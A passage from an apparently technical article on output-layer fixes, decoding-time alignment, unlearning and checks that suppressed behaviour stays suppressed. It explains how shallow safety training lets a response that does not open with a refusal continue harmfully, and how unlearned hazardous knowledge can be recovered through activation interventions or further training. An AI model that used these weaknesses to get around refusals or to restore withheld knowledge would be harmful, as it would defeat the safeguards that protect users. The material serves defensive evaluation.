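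Their method corrects a token only when the model's entropy at that point is above a threshold. This worked better than choosing tokens at random, by position or by the model's attention patterns. In nearly all their tests, correcting between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best results, and correcting more sometimes made the responses worse. Correcting about 20% usually worked as well as generating eight responses and keeping the best, and used roughly a quarter of the computation.

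The exact rule may explain why this can work. If one token has a probability of 99.9%, lowering its logit by 2 still leaves it at 99.3%, so a moderate offset has little effect. But entropy is only a rough guide to which tokens are decisive. A model that starts almost every response to a sensitive topic with "Sorry" has low entropy at the token that needs correcting. The researchers acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens may matter a great deal.

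The main drawback is that the value model has to stay in memory and run alongside the language model. In the standard tests it was as large as the language model, although a 4-billion-parameter value model could also guide models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The reward model that scored the results came from the same family as the one that supplied the training scores, so their scores may have some of the same errors, but a check with GPT-4o as the judge showed the same overall pattern.

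### Using the aligned model as its own guide

If a developer already has both an aligned model and its reference model, a separate value model may be unnecessary. For a perfectly trained aligned model, the exact rule gives

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(v \mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x,c)} = \log M(cv) - \log M(c)$$

The second term is the same for every token, so the difference between the two models' log-probabilities ranks the candidate tokens by $M$. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) chooses the token with the largest difference. Without a restriction, this usually produces gibberish, because the difference can be large even for a token that both models give a very low probability. The method therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the aligned model is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

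On one set of general instructions, this method raised the average reward of a Llama model's responses from 0.68 to 2.21. Generating two responses and keeping the better one, which takes similar computation, reached only 0.85. But the method always picks the token it scores highest, so it is designed to increase reward, not to reproduce the target distribution of alignment training.

The formula also shows why decoding-time realignment is only approximate. At a strength of $\lambda = 0.5$, it uses the square root of $M$, while the exact rule uses the average of the square root of $e^{r/\beta}$. If $e^{r/\beta}$ is 1,000 for one continuation in a hundred and 1 for the rest, realignment multiplies the token's probability by 3.3, while the exact rule multiplies it by 1.3. The difference is small when rewards vary less, which may be why realigned and retrained models performed so similarly in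 the summary tests.

### When the exact correction makes no difference

Token corrections can differ from whole-response corrections without causing harm. In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) have a model reason through a problem several times and then write one answer, favoring tokens that are probable after all of the reasoning attempts. The exact version requires a sum over every way the answer might continue, but their main method omits that sum.

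One experiment tested what token-by-token correction loses by comparing it with a version that keeps eight partial answers and resamples them. Both versions used Qwen3-8B on a set of competitive programming problems. Resampling happened 2.7 times per problem on average, but of the 62 programs that could be compared, 41 were identical in both versions, 15 differed only in variable names or imports, and the other 6 used the same logic in a different form.

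The reasoning probably determined how each program would work, so the choices left for the answer were mostly about wording. The result is therefore weak evidence about refusals, where the first few tokens can determine the whole response.

More exact methods can also be much slower. Arzhantsev and colleagues tested power sampling, which approximates a whole-response temperature by repeatedly rewriting parts of a response and accepting or rejecting each change. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, power sampling took 115 minutes per programming problem, and their own method took 3. Power sampling solved more of these problems than ordinary sampling but fewer than their method, and it did worse than ordinary sampling on mathematics.

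In other tests, the distortion helped. Gareev and colleagues compared local and global normalization in language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, generating 500 candidates to produce each globally normalized text. In most settings, the locally normalized texts were more like human writing, longer, and less repetitive. Global normalization had followed the models' own probabilities more closely, even where those probabilities favored bad text.

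Zenn and Geiping found something similar for correctness. Within a set of questions, the answers a model gave higher probability were often more likely to be right. But changing the decoding method or its settings to produce more probable answers didn't reliably raise accuracy. Sampling exactly at a lower whole-response temperature is useful only if the model's most probable responses are also its best.

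### Comparing whole responses at several lengths

To check a token correction without calculating $M$, a developer can apply the intended correction to complete responses from the uncorrected model, then see whether the token correction gives the same results.

Suppose the uncorrected model writes 100 responses to a harmless request and refuses in 50 of them. The offset of −2 gives each refusal a weight of 0.135, while each other response has a weight of 1. The weighted share of refusals is 6.8 out of 56.8, or 12%. If we draw responses at random in proportion to their weights, we get a sample that people can read, with about 12% refusals. We can then have the token-corrected model write 100 responses to the same request and judge both sets at several lengths. The figures below are invented.

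| Part of the response judged | Refusals, resampled | Refusals, token-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 tokens | 11% | 13% |
| First 100 tokens | 12% | 22% |
| Whole response | 12% | 30% |

The token correction looks right over the first 20 tokens, but many refusals come later. The final difference of 18 points has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The weights for the resampled set must come from the whole response, even when the judge reads only the first 20 tokens, because the intended correction depends on how the response ends.

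The comparison should also cover the helpful answers. The intended correction leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so the token-corrected model's helpful answers should be about as long, varied and useful as the resampled ones. If they are vaguer or more repetitive, the token offsets have changed more than the refusal rate.

This check works best when the uncorrected model produces both kinds of response fairly often. If it refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, 100 responses will contain only about one that isn't a refusal, and the weighted result will depend almost entirely on that one. Getting about 50 non-refusals would take 5,000 responses. The judge's mistakes also matter, since a refusal it misses counts 7.4 times as much as it should.

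If the two sets of responses agree at every length, the token correction is good enough. If they disagree and the resampled responses are better, the developer can try resampling during generation or using a value model, then repeat the comparison. If the resampled responses are poor, the target is wrong, and a more exact method would only match it more closely.

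## Checking what the model still represents after the fix

A model that stops giving an unwanted answer after an output-layer fix still computes whatever led to that answer. Tests of its responses can't show how easily the old behavior would return. Whether this matters depends on what happens to the model next. The moderation classifier may run unchanged on the company's own servers for years, while a language model may go through further training, compression or public release.

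### A feature that vanished only from the output

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies the problem in networks small enough to trace completely. Each network has an encoder that compresses 16 input numbers into a hidden state of four numbers, and an output layer meant to reproduce the original 16. Each input number represents a feature that is present one time in ten, and the number is zero when the feature is absent.

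After the networks had learned this task, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained them again with a penalty on the output for one feature, B. That output then stayed close to zero whether or not B was present, and its AUROC for detecting B was 0.505, about the same as guessing. When the researchers restored one number, the output's original bias, AUROC rose to 0.815 on average across 100 networks.

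A bias is an offset built into the network. The output for B is

$$\text{output} = \max(0,\; s + b)$$

where $s$ is a weighted sum of the hidden state and $b$ is the bias. Suppose three inputs that contain B have $s$ values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and three without B have 0, 0.1 and 0.4. A bias of −1 makes all six outputs zero. With a bias of −0.2, the outputs are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the first three and 0, 0 and 0.2 for the others, so eight of the nine pairs are in the right order. The evidence for B was in the hidden state all along, below the cutoff at zero.

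In a second group of 30 networks, AUROC was 0.853 before the penalty, 0.504 after it, and 0.820 once the old bias was restored. Restoring the weights behind $s$ as well necessarily brought AUROC back to 0.853, because the encoder hadn't changed.

A language model's logits have no cutoff at zero. Subtracting 10 from a token's logit makes the token very rare but doesn't change how that logit ranks the inputs, so anyone who can read the logits can still see the evidence. Samanta and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the cutoff with a smoother function. The penalty shrank the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but AUROC only fell from 0.853 to 0.851.

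A larger output doesn't prove that a model has recovered a feature. In these networks, B and another feature, A, push the hidden state in exactly opposite directions. When the researchers replaced $s + b$ with its absolute value, B's output grew, but it grew most for inputs that contained A and not B, and AUROC fell to 0.159. Adding a positive offset to a token's logit likewise makes the token more probable in every context. A test of whether the model still represents where the token belongs therefore has to include contexts where the token is wrong.

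### When training changes the hidden state too

The result was very different when the penalty could also change the encoder. When the encoder learned as fast as the output layer, restoring the old bias gave an AUROC of only 0.501, compared with 0.820 for the same 30 starting networks with a fixed encoder. The size of B's contribution to the hidden state had fallen from 0.2 to 0.0023.

This can happen without the penalty on B. Samanta and colleagues took networks that had already stopped reporting B and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's contribution fell to 0.0025 when B still appeared in the inputs, but stayed at exactly 0.2 when they set B to zero in every input.

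B fades because it interferes with the other features, which share the same four numbers. Let $e$ be the error of another output without any interference, $c$ the effect of B on that output, and $\xi$ the difference between B and its average. If B is independent of the other features, the expected squared error is

$$E\bigl[(e + c\,\xi)^2\bigr] = E[e^2] + c^2\sigma_B^2$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B. The cross term disappears because $\xi$ averages zero. Any nonzero $c$ makes the error larger, so training pushes $c$ towards zero unless B's own output still needs the information.

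Even then, the hidden state still held some information about B. A probe built from decision trees detected it with an AUROC of 0.722, although a less flexible linear probe reached only 0.511, which is close to chance. When the researchers added a little noise to the hidden state, the tree-based probe's AUROC dropped to 0.502, so the remaining signal was faint.

The paper doesn't claim that language models behave the same way. Features in text depend on one another, so training may preserve a feature even after the model's output stops reflecting it. Small changes to the network also affected the results. With a second trainable layer between the fixed encoder and the output, restoring the old bias raised AUROC only to 0.538.

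### Safety training and the opening of a response

Safety training can change every layer of a language model and still have a shallow effect. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which studied Gemma and Llama-2 models, found that safety training mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. If a response doesn't open with a refusal, the model continues much as it would have before safety training.

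Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation. Once a refusal has begun with "I cannot help with", even a model without safety training can finish the sentence. Training on the rest of the refusal therefore teaches it little. With log loss, the pull on the right token's logit is

$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial z_y}\bigl(-\log p_y\bigr) = 1 - p_y$$

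where $p_y$ is the token's current probability. If the first word of the refusal has a probability of 2%, the pull is 0.98. For a later word with a probability of 99%, it is 0.01.

Their theorem assumes that the untrained model gives nearly 100% probability to every token after some point in the response. Under that assumption, the later tokens contribute little to the training updates, and their probabilities stay close to the original ones. The theorem also limits the size of the training steps and assumes that the model learns to refuse in its opening tokens.

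Real models meet the main assumption only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening of both refusals and harmful answers, but only to around 50%. A token at 50% still has a pull of 0.5, so the argument explains why training has less effect on later tokens, but not why it would have almost none.

Shallow safety training makes mistakes more serious when an offset is used to reduce refusals. Suppose the offset changes the first words of a reply to a harmful request from "I can't" to "Here is". If safety training barely affected the later tokens, the model is unlikely to return to refusing. Tran and colleagues' safety debiasing stops after 20 tokens, but the harm from a wrongly removed refusal may come later in the reply.

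Other training methods also affect later parts of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, averaged over three models. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after a response had started to go wrong. In one test of such cases, 3% to 6% of responses were harmful, compared with 77% to 86% after ordinary refusal training.

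### Suppressed knowledge that comes back

Unlearning means training a finished model to stop giving particular information, ideally until the model behaves as if it had never learned it. Several studies from 2026 found that much of the information was still in the model after unlearning, even though unlearning changes the model's weights and so should reach further than an output-layer fix.

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught two models facts about 200 invented authors, then trained the models to say they didn't know the answers to questions about two of those authors. Qwen2.5-7B's score on English questions about the two authors fell from 93% to 3%. However, its activations changed mainly in the later layers and stayed close to their earlier values in the early and middle layers.

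Intervening on the activations, without retraining, then recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B. The researchers designed the intervention using data about other authors, so it couldn't have supplied the missing answers. But they tuned its strength on the forgotten questions, so these figures are closer to a worst case than an average one.

Further training can accidentally undo unlearning. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget the names of invented authors and then trained it on harmless questions. Training on questions about different authors, phrased like the forgotten ones, brought the names back much more reliably than training on other facts about the same authors, which did little. Rephrasing the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning made the names harder to recover.

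Facts that a model learned in a recent round of training may be easier or harder to remove than knowledge from its original training. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) tested removing hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that came from original training. Their method lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on these subjects from 62.1% to 38.9%. With enough further training on the subject, models regained some of the lost accuracy whichever of the compared methods had been used. Models treated with Das and Roy's method generally regained it more slowly, which they describe as delaying recovery, not preventing it.

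An offset offers less protection than any of these methods. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the offset and get the old behavior back with no training. An output-layer fix can therefore keep dangerous information from users only as long as the developer controls the output.

### Right answers that depend on the last layers

Compression can also bring back errors by accident. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) tracked how the preference between two answers changes from layer to layer in 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main test used 278 pairs of short texts that differed in a detail, such as a "not", that changed the right answer. Deng applied the model's output layer to the activations at each depth to see which answer scored higher.

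The middle layers often favored the wrong answer, and the later layers reversed this before the output. When Deng moved a middle-layer activation into a neutral context, the model produced the wrong word, which suggests that the middle-layer result wasn't just a side effect of reading the activations too early.

If the right answer depends on a late correction, damaging the late layers should bring back the error. Deng tested this in Qwen models by simplifying the weights of those layers. In the small models, answers with the strongest wrong preference in the middle layers were three to seven times as likely to change as those with the weakest. In the 7-billion-parameter versions, the wrong preference was, on average, about twice as strong for answers that failed as for those that survived.

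Another experiment supports the same explanation. Turning off the contribution of the last 15% of layers in Qwen2.5-7B lowered accuracy only from 98% to 95%, but it changed 11% of the answers in the third of questions with the strongest wrong preference and none in the third with the weakest. On questions about who did what to whom, the figures were 29% and 3%.

Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, showed no such pattern, probably because it adds small errors to every layer. The margin between the two answers in the final logits was a better predictor there, and answers with narrow margins were more likely to flip.

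That matters for offsets because they can leave narrow margins. For example, the offset that corrected Model A left the log-odds of two requests only 0.25 from the threshold. If quantization shifted those log-odds by 0.3 toward the threshold, both decisions would be wrong.

Deng also found that training on the right answers alone can correct a model's answers while strengthening the wrong preference in its middle layers. Qwen2.5-1.5B trained this way got every question in a held-out test right, but its wrong preference in those layers grew from 0.129 to 0.360. Adding a penalty for wrong preferences in those layers kept accuracy at 100% and reduced the figure to 0.043.

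This measure alone isn't enough to judge a model. Training Qwen2.5-7B on answers alone also increased the wrong preference, but accuracy after compression of the middle layers rose from 69.6% to 87.2%, compared with 94.3% with the penalty. Llama-3-8B's wrong preference was small to begin with and didn't increase after training on answers alone. Most of the evidence comes from one-word answers and single training runs, so it isn't clear how far it applies to refusals or long conversations.

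### When an unchanged representation helps

A fix that leaves the representation alone can also make use of what is in it. Suppose an image classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds in its training photos were on water. Let shape be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let background be +1 for water and −1 for land. The final layer computes

$$\text{logit for waterbird} = \text{shape} + 2 \times \text{background}$$

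A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and a landbird on water scores −1 + 2 = +1. Both are wrong, and adding an offset to the scores can't reverse their order. But retraining only the final layer on photos where the background no longer predicts the bird can reduce the weight on background to zero. The network then classifies both birds correctly, because it already represented their shapes. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) makes the general case for this approach.

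Safety training may also leave a useful signal of this kind. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of a response and read the model's activations there. A linear classifier trained on these activations distinguished harmful from harmless responses with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Activations at the last generated word were much less useful for telling them apart.

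They then tested models partway through harmful responses. After 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B switched to refusing at most 1.3% of the time on any of four question sets. A version with deeper safety training did so 47% to 61% of the time. Using the linear classifier to detect and stop harmful responses worked nearly 100% of the time, even after 2,500 tokens, and rarely stopped a harmless one.

The model's activations still separated harmful text from harmless text long after its output stopped reflecting the difference. All the harmful responses in these tests came from one model that the researchers had trained to produce them, and other harmful text may be harder to detect. The check also protects users only where the developer runs it.

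Leaving the representation alone also protects the model's other abilities. In Samanta and colleagues' networks, removing B's direction from the hidden state raised A's error from 0.020 to 0.046 because the two features shared an axis. Suppressing B at the output left A's error unchanged. Das and Roy found a similar loss in language models. Unlearning that changed the whole of Qwen3-8B kept 87.4% of its general performance, while their more targeted method kept 95.8%.

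It also lets the moderation company restore the original model the same day if it changes its policy or finds that an offset does more harm than good.

### Choosing checks to fit the use

A pure output-layer fix doesn't change the activations on a given text, so there is no point in comparing them before and after. The useful checks depend on who will run the model and what they will do to it.

| Planned use | Check | What can still go wrong |
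|---|---|---|
| Further training | Train a copy on harmless data and repeat the output tests | Longer training, or different data |
| Compression | Repeat the output tests on the compressed model | A different kind of compression |
| New prompt formats or languages | Ask the same questions in each one | A format or language left out |
| Claiming that information is gone | Try several probes and further training | A better probe, or more training |

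A check that trains the model further should use the kind of data that the developer or its customers will use. It should also include harmless examples phrased like the material the model is supposed to withhold, since these did the most to bring back forgotten names. Yoon and colleagues found that recovery can peak partway through training and then decline, so the copy is worth testing several times during training. A comparison model that never learned the information should go through the same training. If it also starts giving the right answers, the new data may have taught them.

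Further training or compression may make an output-layer correction the wrong size, so the developer should refit it before repeating the tests. After quantization, the developer should first check the cases closest to the threshold. After removing or simplifying layers, a wide margin from the threshold is less reassuring, because the answer may have depended on those layers.

A model that seems to have forgotten facts when tested in one language may still be able to answer questions about them in another. Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B facts in German and then had it unlearn some of them in English. Its score on questions about those facts fell from 16% to 3% in English and from 90% to 49% in German.

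Probes are harder to interpret than the other checks. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned the task from its training examples. Training the same probe on randomly shuffled labels shows how much it can learn without real signal. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes, as Deng did.

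A failed probe proves even less. The linear probe in the small networks missed what the decision trees found, and a probe of the last generated word can miss a signal that is clear at another position. A developer can report that a set of probes found nothing, but this doesn't prove the information is gone.

Many output-layer fixes need none of these checks. The moderation company's correction for class frequencies, for example, relies on the classifier keeping all its evidence about harmful messages. As long as the company runs the classifier itself, doesn't change the weights and doesn't claim to have removed anything, it only needs to test the output on current messages.
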